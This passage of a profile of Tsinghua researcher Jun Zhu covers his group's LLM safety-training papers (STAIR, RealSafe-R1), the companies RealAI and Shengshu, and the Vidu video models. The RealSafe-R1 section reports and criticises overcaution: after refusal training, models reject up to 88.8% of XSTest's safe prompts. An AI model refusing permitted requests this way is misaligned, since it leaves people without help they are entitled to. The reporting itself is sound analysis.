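3. A second model learns from the same ratings to judge reasoning. It can then choose among several attempts when the chatbot is in use.

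The ratings in the second stage combine a score for helpfulness, H, and a score for safety, S, each between −1 and 1:

R = S × H + 2S

This equals S × (H + 2). Since H + 2 is always at least 1, every safe answer gets a positive rating and every unsafe answer a negative one. A fully safe answer scores from 1 if useless to 3 if as helpful as possible. A fully unsafe answer scores from −1 if useless to −3 if as helpful as possible, so detailed help with something harmful gets the lowest rating.

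The researchers used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B. The table gives some of the Llama results. DPO is a standard way of training on preferences, and SACPO is an earlier method for balancing safety with helpfulness.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Resistance to disguised harmful requests (0 to 1) | Toxic prompts from real users refused | Answers preferred to GPT-4's | School maths problems solved |
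|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| DPO | 0.51 | 54.8% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| SACPO | 0.73 | 58.5% | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| STAIR | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% | 87.6% |

Qwen's resistance score rose from 0.38 to 0.85, while its maths performance fell slightly. When Llama also searched among several attempts, it reached 0.94, level with Claude 3.5, a leading commercial model of the time. The search takes extra computation for every answer.

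The STAIR results are good evidence that reasoning can improve safety without making a small model less helpful. They are weaker evidence of security, because the resistance score comes from two published attacks that were not designed to target STAIR. STAIR also beat the team's reproduction of deliberative alignment, a similar method from OpenAI, but the reproduction left out reinforcement learning, which the researchers acknowledge may explain its weaker results.

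*RealSafe-R1* (2025) applied a simpler version of the idea to models that could already reason. Zhu is not an author, although his doctoral student Yichi Zhang led the work and Yinpeng Dong took part. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues gave harmful prompts to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with an explicit instruction to refuse when it identified a clear risk. They then trained five smaller versions of R1 on 15,000 of the refusals and the reasoning behind them.

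In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates the full model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when a separate risk-control system is running. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without that system, so it makes sense to put more of the safety into the model itself.

The largest RealSafe model became much harder to misuse. Its score for complying with disguised harmful requests fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under one attack and from 0.61 to 0.10 under another, and its average on reasoning and truthfulness tests hardly changed. The drawback shows up on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones:

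| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe prompts refused, before → after | Safe prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% |
| 8 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model now refuses nearly nine out of ten of XSTest's safe prompts, so Zhang and colleagues are far too generous in calling the increase in such refusals slight. These prompts are designed to resemble dangerous ones, so the model would not refuse everyday requests at this rate, and it still does well at maths. But it has mostly learned to react to alarming words, the kind of reflex STAIR was supposed to replace.

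Zhu was also a corresponding author of *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which extended MultiTrust to 30 models and examined eight existing methods for making such models more trustworthy. None of the eight improved every aspect of trustworthiness. Methods against made-up facts did not reduce safety risks, and training on refusals tended to make models less helpful. Training on reasoning made models about as safe as training on refusals did, while preserving more of their usefulness.

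The team then combined reasoning data with a more robust image encoder, the part of the model that processes pictures. This raised the overall score of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model, from 48.45 to 69.66. The previous best open model scored 66.29. The combined result does not show how much of the gain came from reasoning, and the team tested its method on its own benchmark. The paper dates from August 2025. No safety paper by Zhu from 2026 was found, but the group publishes so much that there may well be one.

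### Third-generation AI

Bo Zhang, Zhu and their Tsinghua colleague Hang Su proposed a more general remedy in *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence*. They argued that AI would be safer and more reliable if it combined knowledge-driven methods, which use explicit facts and rules, with data-driven methods, which learn from examples.

Zhang often makes this argument on his own. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the Logogram blog, he considers expert systems the first generation of AI and finds them rigid and limited. Machine learning is the second, and he thinks it lacks robustness, controllability and explainability. The third would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

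Adversarial examples help explain the appeal of combining vision with other knowledge. If someone alters a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit, a system that also has data showing a junction ahead could detect the error.

One objection is that the rules still need facts to work on, and a neural network usually has to supply them. If the network misreads the sign, a correct rule about speed limits will give a dangerous answer. Writing down enough knowledge to catch every such mistake would also bring back the rigidity of expert systems. It seems right that knowledge from an independent source, such as a map, could catch some of the errors, but this kind of cross-checking is far from a general solution. The group's experiments don't settle the question, because adversarial training, STAIR and RealSafe-R1 all work by training neural networks on more or better examples.

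### Zhu's own statements

Zhu's public remarks on AI safety are hard to find. No known interview or speech gives his own view of catastrophic risk or regulation, though some may exist, especially in Chinese.

The closest substitutes for a statement by Zhu himself are papers he co-wrote. Kurakin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that attackers might one day use weaknesses like adversarial examples to take control of very powerful AI systems, and they called robustness "an important part of the AI safety problem". Zhu was one of 23 authors, and the passage comes from the general introduction, which the organisers at Google Brain probably wrote. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues called for careful use of multimodal models because of the risk of medical misinformation, biased decisions in hiring and policing, and leaks of personal data. Zhu was a corresponding author, so this paper is better evidence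 of what he is willing to endorse, but it does not address catastrophic risk.

Bo Zhang has been far more outspoken than Zhu. The Logogram essay quotes a 2022 speech in which Zhang said that people had "already lost control" of AI while it was still rudimentary. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if machines develop their own consciousness, and has called for legal limits on misuse and for international cooperation. The essay notes that he is chief scientist at RealAI, which gives him a commercial reason to stress safety. Zhu has not spoken publicly on these points, so it is unclear whether he agrees.

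## Co-founding RealAI and Shengshu Technology

Zhu's two companies make products close to his group's research. RealAI (瑞莱智慧) was founded in July 2018 and Shengshu Technology (生数科技) in March 2023. Shengshu is now moving from video into robotics. Most public information about both companies comes from the companies or from business news that repeats their announcements.

### RealAI

RealAI began with the support of Tsinghua's new Institute for AI. Boynton (2018), in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*, reported the institute's creation on 13 July 2018. Notrice's *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (2024), an English report for the research firm EqualOcean, instead credits the "Institute for AI Industry Research". Zhang Ya-Qin founded that separate Tsinghua institute in 2020, according to its page *About AIR*, so it could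 not have helped set up a company in 2018. The error is probably a mistranslation, because the Chinese name that Notrice gives in brackets is correct.

Zhu's own list of professional activities at Tsinghua University has him as "Chief Scientist and Co-Founder of RealAI" from 2018. It gives no end date, but its newest entries are from 2023. The Logogram essay calls Bo Zhang the chief scientist, so the two men may have shared the title or held it at different times. News reports on RealAI's 2026 funding do not mention Zhu, but they are only a few sentences long. It is unclear whether he still works there.

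Sun (2024), in *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*, quotes Tian Tian, then RealAI's chief executive, as warning that "if we don't address AI safety now, we may not get another chance". Tian also made the commercial argument that safety has to come first because organisations don't trust large models and so rarely use them for serious work. This may well be right, but a company selling safety products would be expected to say it.

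RealAI had two main product lines in 2024, according to Notrice. The "Large Model Security Base" addresses weaknesses in AI models, and the "AI-generated Content Detection Base" addresses harmful uses of generated media. Notrice reported that RealAI had over 300 leading enterprises as customers, including ministries and banks. Two months later, Tian said it had more than 100 clients. The two figures may count different things, but both come from the company and neither is easy to check.

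In RealAI's best-known demonstration, in early 2021, its researchers reportedly put a printed adversarial pattern on a pair of glasses and used them to unlock 19 Android phones set up to recognise someone else's face. The result is weak evidence about whether phones on sale now are vulnerable.

In June 2024 RealAI released a test version of RealBelieve, a detector of AI-generated content for ordinary users. Users can upload text, images, video or audio for checking, and a browser plug-in warns them about probable AI-generated content as they browse. RealBelieve can also check whether a face in a video stream is genuine. RealAI called it the first product in the world to detect generated content in real time.

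Sun's report gives no error rates, which matter a great deal for a tool that runs all the time. Suppose one video call in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and raise 999 false alarms. Fewer than one warning in ten would be correct, and users might soon ignore them.

The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund took part in RealAI's April 2024 round, whose size Notrice does not give. In July 2026 the company completed two more rounds, B1 and B2, together worth several hundred million yuan. The investors included Xinglian Capital (星连资本), a digital trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group and a Tsinghua alumni fund, according to Ke Yang (可杨, 2026) in *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资*. RealAI plans to spend the money on "safe and trustworthy" large-model systems for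 critical business uses. DoNews' *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B1/B2轮融资*, a machine-written notice, gives finance and government as examples of such uses.

### Who founded Shengshu

RealAI incubated Shengshu jointly with the payments company Ant Group and BV Baidu Ventures, according to Zhong Junbo (钟钧渤, 2026) in *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元*. Zhong does not explain what RealAI contributed.

Reports from 2026 consistently describe Zhu as the founder of Shengshu. Dou (2026), in *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser*, writes that Zhu set up the company in 2023. Zhong calls him founder and chief scientist, as does Liu Lishan (刘俐杉, 2026) in *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录*. Zhong lists Fan Bao, Zhu's former doctoral student who led the work on U-ViT, as co-founder and chief technology officer.

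Other people are also called co-founders of Shengshu. *Shengshu Technology Appoints Former ByteDance AI Executive as CEO* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives the title to Tang Jiayu, the first chief executive named in the coverage, and does not mention Zhu. A press release from ShengShu Technology (2026) gives it to Luo Yihang, who joined two years after the company began, so the title evidently doesn't always mean that someone was there at the start. "Co-founder" is still the safest description of Zhu, since he started the company with other people. The press probably calls him "founder" because of his seniority.

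Press reports are less reliable about his other titles. Liu calls him director of Tsinghua's State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems, but Zhu lists himself as its deputy director, and only until 2018.

Luo, who had run an AI business at ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, replaced Tang as chief executive in March 2025. Shengshu said it wanted Luo's commercial experience and industry contacts to help it sell Vidu more widely, and zhangxinyue gives no other explanation. The change fits the usual course of a university start-up that has a working product and needs customers. Tang stayed on as president, in charge of strategy, branding, finance and administration, while Luo took over research and development, products, sales and staff management. Because Luo is responsible for research and development, Zhu, as chief scientist, does not formally run the company's research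 from day to day.

### From short clips to live video

Shengshu and Tsinghua first showed Vidu in April 2024, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, and opened it to users worldwide that July. The table lists the main versions since then and their abilities as the company describes them.

| Date | Version | Main abilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Vidu | Clips of up to 16 seconds at 1080p |
| January 2025 | Vidu 2.0 | Makes a clip in under 10 seconds, at lower cost |
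| January 2026 | Vidu Q3 | Clips of up to 16 seconds with matching sound, several shots and dialogue in several languages |
| July 2026 | Vidu S1 | Live, interactive video at 540p |
| September 2026 | Vidu S2 | Live video at 720p, and live editing of incoming video |

At the first launch, Shengshu claimed that Vidu's performance "fully matches" that of its international counterparts. The obvious comparison was with OpenAI's video model Sora, which the news site TechNode noted could make 60-second clips. OpenAI had not yet released Sora to the public, so outsiders could not compare the two properly.

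The maximum length was still 16 seconds almost two years later. Shengshu had concentrated on speed, sound and control. Vidu's main selling point is now "reference-to-video", in which a user uploads pictures of characters, props and settings, and the model keeps them looking the same throughout the clip. This is useful for advertising and animation, where a character's face must not change between shots.

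Zhu presented Shengshu's Vidu S1 at a conference on 3 July 2026. TMTPost (钛媒体) reports in *生数科技发布实时交互新模型 Vidu S1* (2026) that users can hold a video call with a generated character and direct it by voice for as long as they like. Users can create the character from a picture of a real person, a cartoon or a pet, and choose its voice.

S1 runs at 25 frames per second, an average of 40 milliseconds per frame. It trades detail for speed, since its 960×540 frames have only a quarter as many pixels as 1080p frames. The group's TurboDiffusion research also aims to speed up generation, but TMTPost does not mention whether S1 uses it.

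Vidu S2 followed on 16 September. It consists of two models, according to *生数科技发布Vidu S2，支持实时互动、实时编辑与空间视频* (2026), an AI-generated article by the site JRJ (金融界). S2-Avatar produces interactive characters, and users can add new reference pictures during the conversation. S2-Editing changes the people, clothes, style or background in a video stream while it plays. Shengshu is also experimenting with converting the output into separate left-eye and right-eye images for virtual-reality headsets.

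### Why video might lead to world models

Shengshu now describes itself as a world-model company. Zhu told the news service Yicai that the company wanted "to connect the full chain from perception to action". In Liu's report, he argues that a large, varied dataset centred on video is the most practical basis for a general world model.

To generate a convincing video of a cup sliding off a table, a model has to learn something about how cups fall. Ordinary video is plentiful and needs no human labels, while recordings of robots at work are scarce and expensive. A company could therefore use ordinary video to teach a model how things generally move, then use a smaller amount of robot data to teach it which commands produce which movements.

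Motus, which Shengshu and Tsinghua released in December 2025, is an attempt to do this. It builds on UniDiffuser, an earlier method from Bao and Zhu's group for handling several kinds of data in one diffusion model. UniDiffuser gives each kind of data its own noise level. If one kind is clean and another is pure noise, the network removes the noise in a way that fits the clean data. With video and robot actions, the same network can in principle do two jobs:

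- Given a planned action, it generates a video of what will probably happen.
- Given a video of the desired result, it generates the actions that would produce it.

The first job is that of a world model, and the second is closer to controlling a robot.

Zhu also makes the doubtful claim that the industry is coming to agree on the video route. The Huxiu (虎嗅网) article *3个月狂吸百亿，世界模型打响2026生死卡位战* (2026) describes a sector split between two approaches. Some companies, such as the self-driving car company Momenta, learn from large amounts of unlabelled video. Others, including the robotics companies Spirit AI (千寻智能) and X Square Robot (自变量机器人), rely on data from real machines that act and observe the results. Spirit AI alone raised 4.5 billion yuan in about three months, so investors have not settled on video.

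There is a good argument for the rival approach. A video doesn't record how hard a hand pushed, or what would have happened if it had pushed harder. Huxiu adds that a world model needs many examples of failed actions to learn where the limits are, and that collecting them is slow and costly. Video probably teaches a model a lot about ordinary motion, but a robot also needs to know the effects of its own actions. Motus combines both kinds of data, so Zhu's position is more moderate than "video is enough".

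Shengshu has since announced more robot models. Zhong reports that it released Motubrain in April 2026 as a general "brain" for different types of robot and for long tasks. Dou and Liu still use the name Motus for the company's robot model in reports from April and July, so it is unclear how different the two models are. On 14 September Luo unveiled Motus2, which the company calls "self-evolving" and intends for delicate work with robotic hands. Shengshu says it is working with several leading robotics companies, but Dou's report does not name them.

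The independent evidence mostly concerns video quality. Zhong reports that Vidu Q3 ranked second at its release on the video leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The leaderboard is based on people choosing between pairs of clips without knowing which model made them. The ranking is good evidence that Vidu was among the best video generators in early 2026, although it may have changed since.

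It is weak evidence for a world model, because viewers may prefer a beautiful clip in which the cup falls too slowly. Huxiu finds that the field has no standard tests of physical prediction, and Ebrun (亿邦动力网), in *从视频到世界模型 生数科技在造具身智能的通用大脑* (2026), likewise attributes many of the field's disputes to the lack of a common standard. Liu reports that Motus can handle unfamiliar tasks without extra training and work with different robot bodies, but cites no test results. A more convincing test would have outsiders use the model to control a robot in a place new to it and count how often it succeeded.

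### Funding and the plan to list in Hong Kong

Shengshu's valuation rose from $100 million after its first round, according to zhangxinyue, to more than $2 billion after its April 2026 round, according to Zhong.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Pre-A | "Millions of dollars" | Baidu and the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund |
| September 2025 | A | Several hundred million yuan | Bohua Capital |
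| February 2026 | A+ | Over 600 million yuan | Xinglian Capital |
| April 2026 | B | Nearly 2 billion yuan | Alibaba Cloud |
| July 2026 | B+ | $500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) | Not named by Liu or Zhong |

The three 2026 rounds total almost 6 billion yuan. Liu calls the July round the largest single investment so far in a Chinese company building general world models. That claim depends on how one defines the field, since Kling, a rival video generator owned by Kuaishou, has raised $2.8 billion.

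Pandaily's *Shengshu Technology Secures Hundreds of Millions in New Funding* (2025) puts the company's revenue at about $20 million a year in September 2025, when it last gave a figure, and reports over 400 million videos generated. The valuation seven months later was about 100 times that revenue. Sales may have grown quickly by then, but investors are clearly paying for the growth they expect.

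In August 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Shengshu was considering a Hong Kong listing (cited in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *新股IPO丨AI視頻平台生數科技據悉考慮來港上市 阿里持股*, 信報財經新聞, 2026). Shengshu hoped to raise more than $500 million, possibly in 2027, and was working with two Chinese investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities. All three companies declined to comment, according to JRJ's *新股消息* (2026).

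The plan is plausible because Shengshu had already become a joint-stock company on 30 March, a normal step before a listing, and its competitor PixVerse is reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong too. Zhong notes that the size and timing could still change. There is no later news of a filing, but that may not mean much because Hong Kong lets some technology companies file confidentially.

### Making fakes and detecting them

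Zhu helped found one company that generates realistic video and another that detects it. Xinglian Capital and the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund have invested in both companies.

The two companies' products have come closer to directly opposing each other. RealBelieve checks whether a face in a live video is genuine, while Vidu S1 can turn a picture of a real person into a character that talks on a video call. Sun's article on RealBelieve mentions a fraud in Hong Kong in which criminals imitated a company's finance chief on a video call, and an employee's mistake cost the company HK$200 million. The fraud happened more than two years before S1 came out. There is no evidence that anyone has used Vidu for such a crime, though a similar tool could plausibly help someone commit one.

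Criticizing the same people for profiting from both fake videos and their detection seems too harsh, since many other companies make video generators and fakes would spread without Vidu. Experience of building generators may also help people build detectors. It matters more in practice whether Shengshu gives RealAI and other detection companies early access to its new models, so that they can update their detectors before the models are released to the public. Neither Zhu nor either company is known to have commented on this or on the apparent conflict between the two businesses.

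Labels are another safeguard. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required video-generation services, including Vidu in China, to put a visible label on their videos and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The labels help when users are honest, but someone who wants to deceive can crop out a visible label or strip the metadata.

It is unclear how Vidu applies these labels, what requests it blocks, or whether it checks that a real person has agreed to appear as a character. Reports on its launches and funding do not cover these questions, nor do they mention specific criticism of Vidu or a reply from the company. They are business news, so these omissions are not evidence that Vidu lacks safeguards or critics. Consent matters most for S1 and S2, which can use a real person's likeness in a live conversation.
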